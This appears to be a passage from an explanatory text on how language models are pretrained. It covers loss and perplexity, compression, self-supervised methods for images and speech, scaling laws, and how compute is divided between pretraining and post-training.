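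Cross-entropy gives a model partial credit when it assigns some probability to the true token but more to another reasonable one. "Paris is the", for example, could continue with "capital", "largest" or "most". Counting wrong guesses, the starting point of *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for general readers, is simpler but gives no such credit. On average, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so if "capital" follows in a quarter of cases, the best probability to give it is 0.25. Confident mistakes produce a high loss, such as 6.9 when the true token had a probability of 0.001.

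The loss also determines how strongly each exercise changes the model. The last layer gives every token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the true token, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is its probability minus 1. That is −0.75 for "capital" and −0.10 for "France", so the training program changes the model much more to raise the score of "capital". Tokens that the model already predicts well have little effect on it.

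### Perplexity as a number of choices

Perplexity converts the loss into an effective number of choices:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing the roll of a fair die. The model's perplexity on the example sentence is about 2.9, averaged over easy and hard positions. It gave "France" a far higher probability than "is".

OpenAI's published loss figures can be converted in the same way because they are averages of negative natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is equivalent to about 2.5 choices per token, and a later model's loss of 0.76 to about 2.1. The typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) therefore rose from 40% to 47%.

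These numbers are low partly because of the test data, a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times. Code repeats names and follows strict rules, which makes it easier to predict than a novel. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had a perplexity of 18.4 on a collection of unpublished books, but the texts are too different to conclude that GPT-4 predicts seven times better. OpenAI keeps the snapshot out of its training data. *Language Models* warns that a powerful model tested on text it had memorised could get close to a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

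The tokenizer affects the result too. Suppose another one splits "capital" into "cap" and "ital", and the model predicts the whole sentence as well as before. The total loss is still 6.32, but dividing it by seven predictions instead of six gives 0.90, and the perplexity drops from 2.9 to 2.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, as suggesting that companies be compared by bits per byte instead. That measure divides the total loss by the length of the text, so splitting the text differently doesn't change it. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, which is directly comparable because Microsoft used the same code and tokenizer.

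No model can reach a loss of zero on new text, because some of it is unpredictable, such as whether a programmer names a variable "total" or "sum". OpenAI does not know how low the loss on its test data could go, according to a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*. The company expects progress to look slower as models approach that minimum, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability. The claim about ability is a guess, because nobody has yet seen a model near the minimum.

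### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

A language model can also shrink a file without losing any of it. The method is arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, and *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes how it works with a language model. For the example sentence, assuming that the receiver already has the word "Paris", the steps are:

1. Take the interval from 0 to 1 and give each possible next token a slice as wide as its probability. The slice for "is" has a width of 0.1.
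2. Divide that slice in the same way. The slice for "the" is a fifth of it, with a width of 0.02.
3. Continue to the end of the sentence. The last slice has a width of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0018.
4. Store a short binary number that picks out this slice.

A receiver with the same model can draw the same slices, see where the number falls at each step, and recover the sentence exactly. A narrower slice needs a longer number. The number here takes about −log₂ 0.0018 = 9.1 bits, or at most 11 with rounding, whereas the 26 characters after "Paris" take 208 bits as plain text.

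The 9.1 bits are the total loss of 6.32 divided by ln 2, so any change that lowers a model's loss on a text also shortens the compressed file. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that the size of the file depends almost entirely on how good the predictions are. This is why OpenAI describes pretraining as training a compressor.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested this on one gigabyte each of text, photographs and speech. The table shows the compressed size, as a share of the original, for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and two ordinary compression programs.

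| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |

Llama did this while seeing only 2,048 bytes at a time. With pieces that short, gzip shrank the text only to 48.1% of its original size. A larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, shrinks the same kind of text about 12-fold, according to *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024). Some of the Wikipedia text was probably in the models' training data, which would inflate the results. That can't explain the results on photographs and speech, since Llama had trained on text. It must have learned ways of finding patterns that also work on other kinds of data.

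Llama is impractical for compressing a single gigabyte, though, because the receiver also needs the model, whose parameters take up 14 gigabytes.

### What a model has to learn in order to predict

Some predictions require only grammar. *Intuitions on Language Models* (Wei, 2024) gives the example "In my free time, I like to", which can continue with "code" but not with "banana". Other predictions require facts. A model can give "France" a high probability after "Paris is the capital of" only if its parameters store that fact in some form. Arithmetic can also improve predictions. After "17 × 24 =" on a page of solved exercises, a model that can calculate 408 will have a lower loss than one that predicts only that a number comes next.

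A model can't memorise all its training text, which would also lower the loss, because the text is far too large. At about four bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens used for Apertus come to roughly 60 terabytes. Its 70 billion parameters take up 0.14 terabytes in 16-bit format, about 430 times less. Methods take up less room than memorised answers. For example, a method for multiplying three-digit numbers is much smaller than a list of answers for all 810,000 possible pairs. Training also favours methods because each step averages over millions of tokens, so a change that improves many predictions outweighs one that improves a single prediction.

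GPT-3 was early evidence that this works. It was trained only to predict the next token in text, mostly from the internet. According to the essayist Gwern, when given examples in a prompt, it could do arithmetic, translate into English, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies from the SAT, an American university entrance test.

The exercise is wasteful, however, because it treats every token as equally worth predicting. In a post quoted by Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares pretraining to a closed-book test of reciting arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words. Models even memorise hashes, the long strings of characters that programs use to identify data. Karpathy says this happens because examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the text, so a model can't learn to think without also absorbing a lot of knowledge. The team behind GPT-4.5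 estimates that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently from data than people do, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

### Why a low loss does not prove understanding

A model may predict well without having learned the rule behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this by simulating many solar systems using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict each planet's next position from the sequence of its earlier ones. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

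The researchers then trained the model further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. If it had been using Newton's law to predict the orbits, this should have been easy. Its predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems were tested. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned rules of thumb. They found something similar with the board game Othello, where models seemed to track which moves were legal next instead of the state of the board.

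More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that gravitational forces failed to emerge even in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens of orbits. But both studies used fairly small models and data that contained only positions. A large language model is also trained on physics textbooks that state Newton's law, so these results reveal little about what such a model has learned. They do show that accurate prediction alone is not enough evidence that a model has learned the underlying law.

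Averaging can also hide a decisive mistake. Suppose a model has to copy 999 zeros followed by a one, and gives zero a probability of 99.9% at every position. It gets the last digit wrong, yet its average loss is only 0.008 and its perplexity 1.008. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a wide class of transformers, if a model can copy one sequence of any length with near certainty, there are others that it copies wrongly with almost no increase in perplexity. The paper also reports the same trend, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

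The loss can also rank a less accurate model first. Take two models that answer yes-or-no questions:

- One is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its loss is 0.47.
- The other is right 85% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 85%. Its loss is 0.42.

Veličković and colleagues treat this as a flaw, since a developer who chose between the models by their loss would pick the weaker one. Whether it is a flaw depends on how the model will be used. Someone who needs to know when to double-check an answer may prefer the weaker model, because its stated confidence is accurate.

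The loss is still useful. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that models which compress text better also tend to score higher on tests of ability. According to thezvi, Jakub Pachocki says that OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics once the company moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. This is evidence against the idea that prediction teaches only surface patterns, although later training probably contributed. Pachocki also accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so developers still have to test a model on actual tasks to find out what it can do.

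### Masked words, matched views and noise

Next-token prediction suits models that write, because a model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text. Other kinds of self-supervised learning work better for some other purposes.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in blanks. Its training program picked 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and had the model predict the picked tokens from the words on both sides. In "Paris is the ___ of France", the words "of France" help a lot, but a model predicting the next token would not have seen them. The program left a tenth of the picked tokens visible and replaced another tenth with random ones, so that the model would not come to rely on blanks, which real text doesn't have.

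Developers train a model to fill in blanks when the whole text is available from the start, as in search or sorting documents. But each pass gives the model only about a seventh as many predictions to learn from as next-token prediction does, and the model is awkward to use for writing. Filling in blanks also works for images. Kaiming He and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network can learn well with 75% of each image hidden. So much can be hidden because neighbouring parts of an image resemble each other.

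Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise what is in a picture without predicting every pixel. In SimCLR, a method that Ting Chen and colleagues at Google published in 2020, the program makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers and is trained to match it with the other copy of the same photograph, out of all the copies in the batch. A batch of 4,096 photographs gives 8,192 copies, so each copy has one correct match and 8,190 wrong ones. The loss is again a cross-entropy, with the other copies taking the place of the vocabulary.

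Without the wrong candidates, the network could match every pair perfectly by giving every image the same numbers. DINO, which Mathilde Caron and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2021, instead trains a "student" network to give the same output as a "teacher" network that is given a different crop of the image. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's, and two adjustments to the teacher's output keep it from becoming the same for every image. Meta trained the 2025 version, DINOv3, on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images.

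Developers use these networks to classify images, outline objects or estimate distances. People still influence what the networks learn by choosing how to alter the images. If the program changes colours at random, for example, the network learns to ignore colour, which makes it less suited to telling ripe fruit from unripe.

To generate images, video or sound, developers often use diffusion. In the version that Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published in 2020, the training program mixes each image with random noise:

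noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image remains. For example, if a is 0.64, a pixel value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.5 combine to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. The network receives the noisy image and predicts the noise. If it predicts −0.3 for this pixel, the squared error is 0.04. The program has the right answer because it added the noise itself. To create a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over 1,000 steps in the original version. A generator that follows written instructions also needs images with descriptions.

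### From layer-by-layer training to GPT-2

Pretraining without labels is older than language models of this kind. In the early 2000s, researchers had trouble training networks with many layers from random starting values. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got around this by training one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model images of handwritten digits, the next learned to model the output of the first, and labels were added only at the top. After a final adjustment of the whole network, it misclassified 1.25% of the test digits. Within a few years, faster chips, larger labelled datasets and better network designs made layer-by-layer training unnecessary, and for a while most of the progress in image recognition came from training with labels.

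Andrew Dai and Quoc Le applied the idea to text in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015). They first trained a network either to predict the next word or to reproduce a passage it had just read. They then used its parameters as the starting point for training a network to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Starting from these parameters instead of random values reduced the error rate from 13.5% to between 7% and 8%.

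GPT-1 and BERT did the same on a larger scale in 2018, using the transformer, a 2017 design that processes a whole text in parallel. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and learned next-token prediction from more than 7,000 unpublished books. BERT had up to 340 million and learned from books and Wikipedia. Both still needed training on labelled examples for each task. After that training, GPT-1 set new records on 9 of the 12 tasks that OpenAI tried.

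OpenAI dropped that last step when it tested GPT-2 in 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had trained on 8 million web pages. To get a summary of an article, OpenAI added "TL;DR:" to the end, as people on the internet do before a summary, and let the model continue the text. The summaries were poor, but nobody had trained the model to write them. OpenAI now describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. A year later, GPT-3 users could often type a few examples into the prompt instead of using a labelled dataset.

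## Deciding whether to use labels: why most pretraining does without them

Developers have four main reasons to pretrain without labels. Labelling trillions of tokens would cost far more than the training itself. A model can learn more from each token of text than from most labels, what it learns carries over to other tasks, and adding text and computation lowers the loss predictably. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. In speech and vision, training with transcripts, captions or labels has sometimes worked as well as training without them, or better.

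### What it would cost to label 15 trillion tokens

Suppose a developer paid people $10 an hour to read the 15 trillion tokens that Apertus trained on and to give each document one label, such as its topic. That much text is about 11.25 trillion words. At 250 words a minute:

11.25 trillion ÷ 250 ÷ 60 = 750 million hours

750 million hours × $10 = $7.5 billion

The labelling would take 375,000 people a year of full-time work. The reference run's computation would cost about $219 million on H100s at the October 2026 price, and the labels would cost 34 times as much. Even if labellers were paid $2 an hour, the labels would cost $1.5 billion.

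The developer would also get little for the money. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, labelling each document once produces 15 billion labels, while next-token prediction provides 15 trillion answers from the same text without paying anyone to label it. People could match that number by spending one second judging each token, but the cost would rise to about $42 billion.

By this calculation, paying people to label all the text is impractical, but a large company could afford the $75 million it would cost to label one per cent. Post-training does use labels on this smaller scale.

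Software can also do the labelling. A model with 10 billion active parameters could read all 15 trillion tokens using 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3% of the reference run's computation. But its labels would contain little that it had not already learned, so they are more useful for choosing training text than as the main thing to learn from.

### How much each example can teach

Text also gives a model more to learn from than most labels do. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the outcome of a fair coin toss. If the model gave the right answer a probability of *p*, learning that answer provides −log₂ *p* bits.

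The philosopher Toby Ord applied this to language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). An untrained model treats 50,000 to 100,000 tokens as equally likely, so the right one provides about 16 bits. Once the model's predictions reflect how common each token is, that drops to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, when the model can already predict a lot from the context, Ord estimates about 3 bits.

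An image label that picks one of 1,000 categories provides at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. That is more than a token provides late in training, but a vision network uses more computation per label than a language model uses per token. It may split the image into 256 patches and process each one much as a language model processes a token.

In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score provides at most 1 bit of information, which happens when the model passes half the time. At a success rate of 90% the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. The model may also have to write thousands of tokens before it gets the score.

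| Training example | Bits in the answer | Bits per token or patch |
|---|---|---|
| One token of text, at the start of pretraining | up to 16 | up to 16 |
| One token of text, later in pretraining | about 3 | about 3 |
| An image with one of 1,000 labels | up to 10 | up to 0.04 |
| A pass-or-fail attempt of 10,000 tokens | up to 1 | up to 0.0001 |
| A pass-or-fail attempt of 1 million tokens | up to 1 | up to 0.000001 |

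The argument for learning without labels is older than today's language models. In 2014, Geoffrey Hinton pointed out that the brain has about 10^14 connections but a person lives for only about 10^9 seconds, which leaves 100,000 connections to set every second. Only the senses provide that much information, so the brain must do much of its learning without labels. Yann LeCun made a similar point in a 2016 talk by comparing intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top.

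*LoRA Without Regret*, by the American AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, offers experimental support for the low figure for reinforcement learning. The company trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is at most 320,000 bits, which a small number of parameters should be enough to store. Freezing the model and training an add-on with only 3 million parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion. When the team trained on written examples instead, small add-ons fell behind once there was more data than they could hold.

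### Why bits do not measure usefulness

Thinking Machines Lab counted 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The model learned at most one bit from each, or 5.3 million bits in total. At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides as much information in about 1.8 million tokens, which is roughly one training step of a large model.

DeepSeek spent $5.3 million pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which provided up to 44 trillion bits, or about 8 million bits per dollar. It spent $202,000 training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and got 26 bits per dollar. Yet this training made the model far more useful for mathematics, so a bit from reinforcement learning can be worth much more than a bit from web text.

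Much of the information in text is not worth learning. Each digit in a list of random numbers provides 3.3 bits, but the list contains nothing to learn. Ord's example is the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board. By contrast, whether a solution worked is almost always relevant to the task. The bit counts are also upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training.

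The bit count is more useful for explaining why pretraining comes first. A model that fails every attempt gets no information from a pass-or-fail score, and an untrained model would fail almost every attempt at a hard problem. Pretraining makes it good enough to succeed sometimes.

Ord also suspects that reinforcement learning improves a model's performance on the tasks it is trained on without bringing the breadth that pretraining did. If he is right, a developer could partly get around the problem by training on more kinds of tasks or by giving partial credit, which provides more than one bit of information per attempt.

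### Pretrained models against models trained from scratch

Pretraining is worth doing only if what a model learns from predicting text helps with other tasks. The direct test is to train two networks with the same architecture on the same task, one pretrained and the other starting from random values.

In 2018, OpenAI pretrained GPT-1 on unlabelled text and then trained it on labelled examples. The model averaged 74.7 points on a set of language tasks, compared with 59.9 for the same network trained on the same labelled examples without pretraining.

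In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code, some starting from random values and others already trained on ordinary text. For each pretrained network, they calculated how much more Python a network starting from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. For a network with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth roughly 1,000 times as much Python as the network had seen.

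When Python was scarce, the benefit followed a simple formula:

extra data's worth ≈ 19,000 × (characters of Python)^0.18 × (parameters)^0.38

Pretraining replaces 2.4 times as much data when the model has ten times as many parameters. If there is ten times as much Python code to train on, the amount of data that pretraining replaces, relative to the code available, falls by a factor of 6.6. Pretraining therefore helps most when the model is large and examples of the task are scarce, which is the usual situation for a company that wants one model to do thousands of different things.

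Pretraining can also do harm. Hernandez and colleagues found that networks with only 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained, once they had more than 100 million characters of Python to learn from. The pretrained networks seemed unable to adapt fully. The team did not establish whether this also happens to large models, or whether better training settings would prevent it. The comparison also leaves out the computation used for pretraining, which is reasonable only if many later tasks share the same pretrained model.

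Recent work often tests transfer by freezing the pretrained network instead. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) left the parameters of Meta's vision network unchanged and trained a single simple layer on top to outline objects in photographs. This scored 55.9 on a standard test, and a more elaborate add-on raised the score to 63.0, matching the best specialised systems. The result shows that the network had learned something widely useful, but it does not show how much pretraining added, because there was no copy trained from scratch for comparison.

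A model can pretrain successfully and still fail to transfer to a later task, as Vafa and colleagues found with planetary orbits. Pretraining on a broad mix of text makes such failures less likely, because the data already contains more of what a later task needs.

### What scaling laws predict

A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run wants to know beforehand what it will get. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that predict the loss of a larger one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

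loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. The team's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The formula explains why DeepMind's Gopher was a poor use of computation. The team predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would do better with the same amount of computation, and built Chinchilla to test this.

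| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Being smaller hurts Chinchilla a little, but the extra data helps it more. In practice, it answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

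Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommend about 3.2 times as many of each. They attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and normally shrinks over a run. The OpenAI team had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

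Hoffmann's team estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways, and all three indicated that the two should grow at nearly the same rate. The method based on a formula favours extra data slightly more than the other two. The evidence at large scale was limited because Gopher and Chinchilla were the only comparable large runs.

Scaling laws also apply to labelled data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) traces their modern study to Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, whose 2017 work included image classification and speech recognition with labels. Unlabelled data makes them much easier to exploit. With β at 0.28, halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens. A developer using web text can collect more, at least until the supply runs short, but one paying for labels would face a bill about 12 times as high.

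The predictions also hold only for a fixed training method. In 2026, Magic trained four models of increasing size, each with about ten times the compute of the one before, and their loss on unseen research papers fell from 0.527 bits per byte to 0.463, 0.407 and 0.383. But Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't help large ones. Developers can use a scaling law to predict the results of the same method with more compute, but it is less reliable for judging a new idea from small experiments.

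### Why developers now use more tokens per parameter

Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Under this rule, the reference run of 10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Most developers now use more tokens per parameter.

| Model | Year | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
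|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | over 650 |

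Developers train models above the ratio mainly to reduce the cost of running them later. The rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it leaves out the cost of using the model after release. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training far above the ratio as a deliberate way to get a small model that is cheap to use.

For example, the reference run could produce a model with 500 billion active parameters by training on 33 trillion tokens, or 67 per parameter. Each token this model reads or writes in use takes about 0.8 trillion fewer FLOP than with the 910-billion-parameter model. Over 100 trillion tokens, this saves about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as the whole training run used. Reinforcement learning also takes less computation with a smaller model.

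DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, so their ratios of tokens to parameters would be much lower if one counted all the parameters instead of only the active ones. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) also cites a finding that better data lowers the ideal number of tokens per parameter. So the 20-to-1 rule describes DeepMind's data and methods in 2022 and does not apply to every model.

### Speech: learning from transcripts

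OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper did well with labels and no self-supervised pretraining. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already came with transcripts. At the time, academic datasets of transcribed speech typically had about 1,000 hours, while the largest unlabelled training set had a million.

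The researchers who built Whisper objected that unlabelled pretraining teaches a network to represent speech but not to transcribe it. Someone still has to fine-tune the network on transcripts, and if these all come from one dataset, the network may learn that dataset's quirks. Models trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, could match or beat a person on similar recordings but made about twice as many errors as a person on other speech. Whisper came close to human accuracy on a range of datasets without training on any of them.

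Whisper's success is compatible with the argument about cost, because OpenAI did not pay for the transcripts. It could have done so, though. If transcribing an hour of audio took four hours of work at $10 an hour, 680,000 hours of audio would have cost about $27 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of labelling web text. Instead, the team put its effort into filtering. It removed transcripts that other software had probably written, which often lacked commas or were entirely in capitals, and inspected the worst sources by hand.

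Transcripts also contain much more information than ordinary labels. At 150 words a minute, the transcript of an hour of speech is about 12,000 tokens long. Whisper learned to predict each token from the audio and the text before it, so its training closely resembled the pretraining of a language model.

This approach works less well for languages with few transcripts. Whisper's data included 117,000 hours of speech in 96 languages other than English, an average of about 1,200 hours each. For *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta pretrained networks with up to 7 billion parameters on unlabelled speech in more than 1,600 languages, then fine-tuned them on transcripts. It also released transcribed speech for over 300 languages, averaging only 10 hours each. For many of them, this was the first such collection, so a method that needed hundreds of transcribed hours could not have been used.

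### Images: captions and labels against images alone

Labels and captions have been most successful in vision. Google trained networks on private collections of labelled images that grew from 300 million to several billion. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. It used contrastive learning to match each image to its caption rather than to another copy of the image. CLIP could then sort photographs into categories it had never trained on by checking which description, such as "a photo of a dog", fitted each one best.

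Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with the best networks of both kinds. The first two tests in the table measure how often a network names the main object correctly. ObjectNet uses deliberately difficult photographs. The last test measures how well the network outlines everything in a scene.

| Network | Learned from | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Outlining (ADE20k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B (Google) | Labels | 89.5% | 74.3% | – |
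| Perception Encoder (Meta) | Captions | 89.3% | 80.2% | 38.9 |
| SigLIP 2 (Google) | Captions | 89.1% | 78.6% | 42.7 |
| DINOv3 (Meta) | Images alone | 88.4% | 79.0% | 55.9 |

DINOv3 is within about a point of the others on ImageNet and far ahead on outlining objects. The ViT-22B results come from a slightly different procedure, so small gaps between it and the rest mean little. The large gap in outlining makes sense, because captions describe a picture as a whole and rarely include where each object ends. Learning from images alone also works for satellite photographs and tissue samples, which seldom come with captions.

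People still influenced what DINOv3 learned by choosing its images. Meta started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. Software grouped them by similarity and drew a balanced selection of 1.7 billion, and the team added images resembling those in existing research collections. In a shorter trial, a model trained on this mix identified plant and animal species with 87.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for one trained on unselected images. A tenth of the training batches came from ImageNet, without its labels. People had assembled that collection by category, which probably helped DINOv3 on the ImageNet test.

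A fairer test of whether captions help uses the same images with and without them. Fan, Tong and colleagues ran this test on 2 billion images in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025). They trained CLIP networks on the images with captions and "Web-DINO" networks on the images alone, then connected each network to the same language model, which answered questions about pictures. The table gives average scores for networks with 2 billion parameters.

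| Network | Training images | All questions | Questions about charts and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All, with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | All | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | The 50.3% that contain text | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 53.7 | 40.4 |

At this size, captions helped when both networks were trained on all the images. But CLIP largely stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO kept improving and scored higher on average from 5 billion. The largest Web-DINO, with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.2 after training on 8 billion images, counting repeats. SigLIP 2 scored 56.3 at the same image resolution, but was trained on 45 billion. Captions therefore seem to reduce the model size needed more than they raise the limit of what a network can learn.

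The results for selected images are weaker evidence. Fan and colleagues compared Web-DINO networks trained on selected images with a CLIP network trained on the full collection, and CLIP might also have improved with the same selection. Choosing the images also relied on language. A model that understands both images and text picked out the charts and documents, and the original collection of 2 billion images had been assembled by searching captions for a wide range of concepts.

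A network trained only on images cannot name what an image shows until someone connects it to words. Siméoni and colleagues did this for DINOv3 after pretraining by keeping the vision network fixed, adding two layers on top, and training a text network to match images with their captions.

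## Dividing compute between pretraining and later training

After pretraining, a developer spends additional computation to turn the base model into a system that people can use. In 2022 this took OpenAI less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. By 2025 xAI was using about as many chips for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether later training gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already has. Some of the best evidence on this question is the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

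### What later training changes

According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is an early example of how much a small amount of post-training can improve a model. Long Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on written answers, then used reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of answers people preferred. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

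Developers later used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Training then makes attempts that ended in a correct answer more likely. Habits such as checking a result or starting again become more common when they lead to more correct answers, even if nobody has written examples of them.

In *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a 2025 interview by Patel, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that reinforcement learning could now bring language models to the level of human experts, given the right feedback. He added that there was conclusive evidence of this only in competitive programming and mathematics. In both fields, a program can check the answers automatically.

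### Why writing attempts takes so many chip-hours

Utilisation is low in reinforcement learning because the chip must read the parameters from its memory again for every token the model writes.

An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. In 16-bit format a parameter takes up 2 bytes, and writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so a chip that writes a single text does one FLOP for each byte it reads:

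3.35 trillion FLOP per second ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 0.3% of peak speed

Writing many attempts at the same time helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With 64 attempts, the limit rises to about 22%. But the chip must also store and reread intermediate results for every attempt. These grow as the text gets longer, so fewer attempts fit in memory when chains of thought are long.

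Attempts also differ in length, so some chips finish early and wait for the others. The GPUs that adjust the model may have to wait too, as they did for Olmo 3. Newer hardware reduces some of these losses. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expects Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips closely, to improve on older eight-chip servers more for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

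If, for example, reinforcement learning takes a tenth as many FLOP as pretraining but runs at 10% utilisation instead of pretraining's 35%, it needs 0.1 × 35 ÷ 10 = 0.35 times as many chip-hours. It then accounts for 9% of the two stages' combined FLOP but 26% of their chip-hours, and its share of chip-hours is closer to its share of the cost.

### From under 2% to the scale of pretraining

Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). For the largest InstructGPT, they reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for training on written answers, or 0.1% of the pretraining compute, and 60 for reinforcement learning, or 1.6%.

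The share of compute that DeepSeek used for post-training rose from 0.2% for V3 to 5.5% for R1. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of its pretraining cost.

| Model | Year | Later training compared with pretraining | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) | 2022 | 1.8% | FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 0.2% | GPU-hours |
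| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 2025 | 5.5% | Rental cost |
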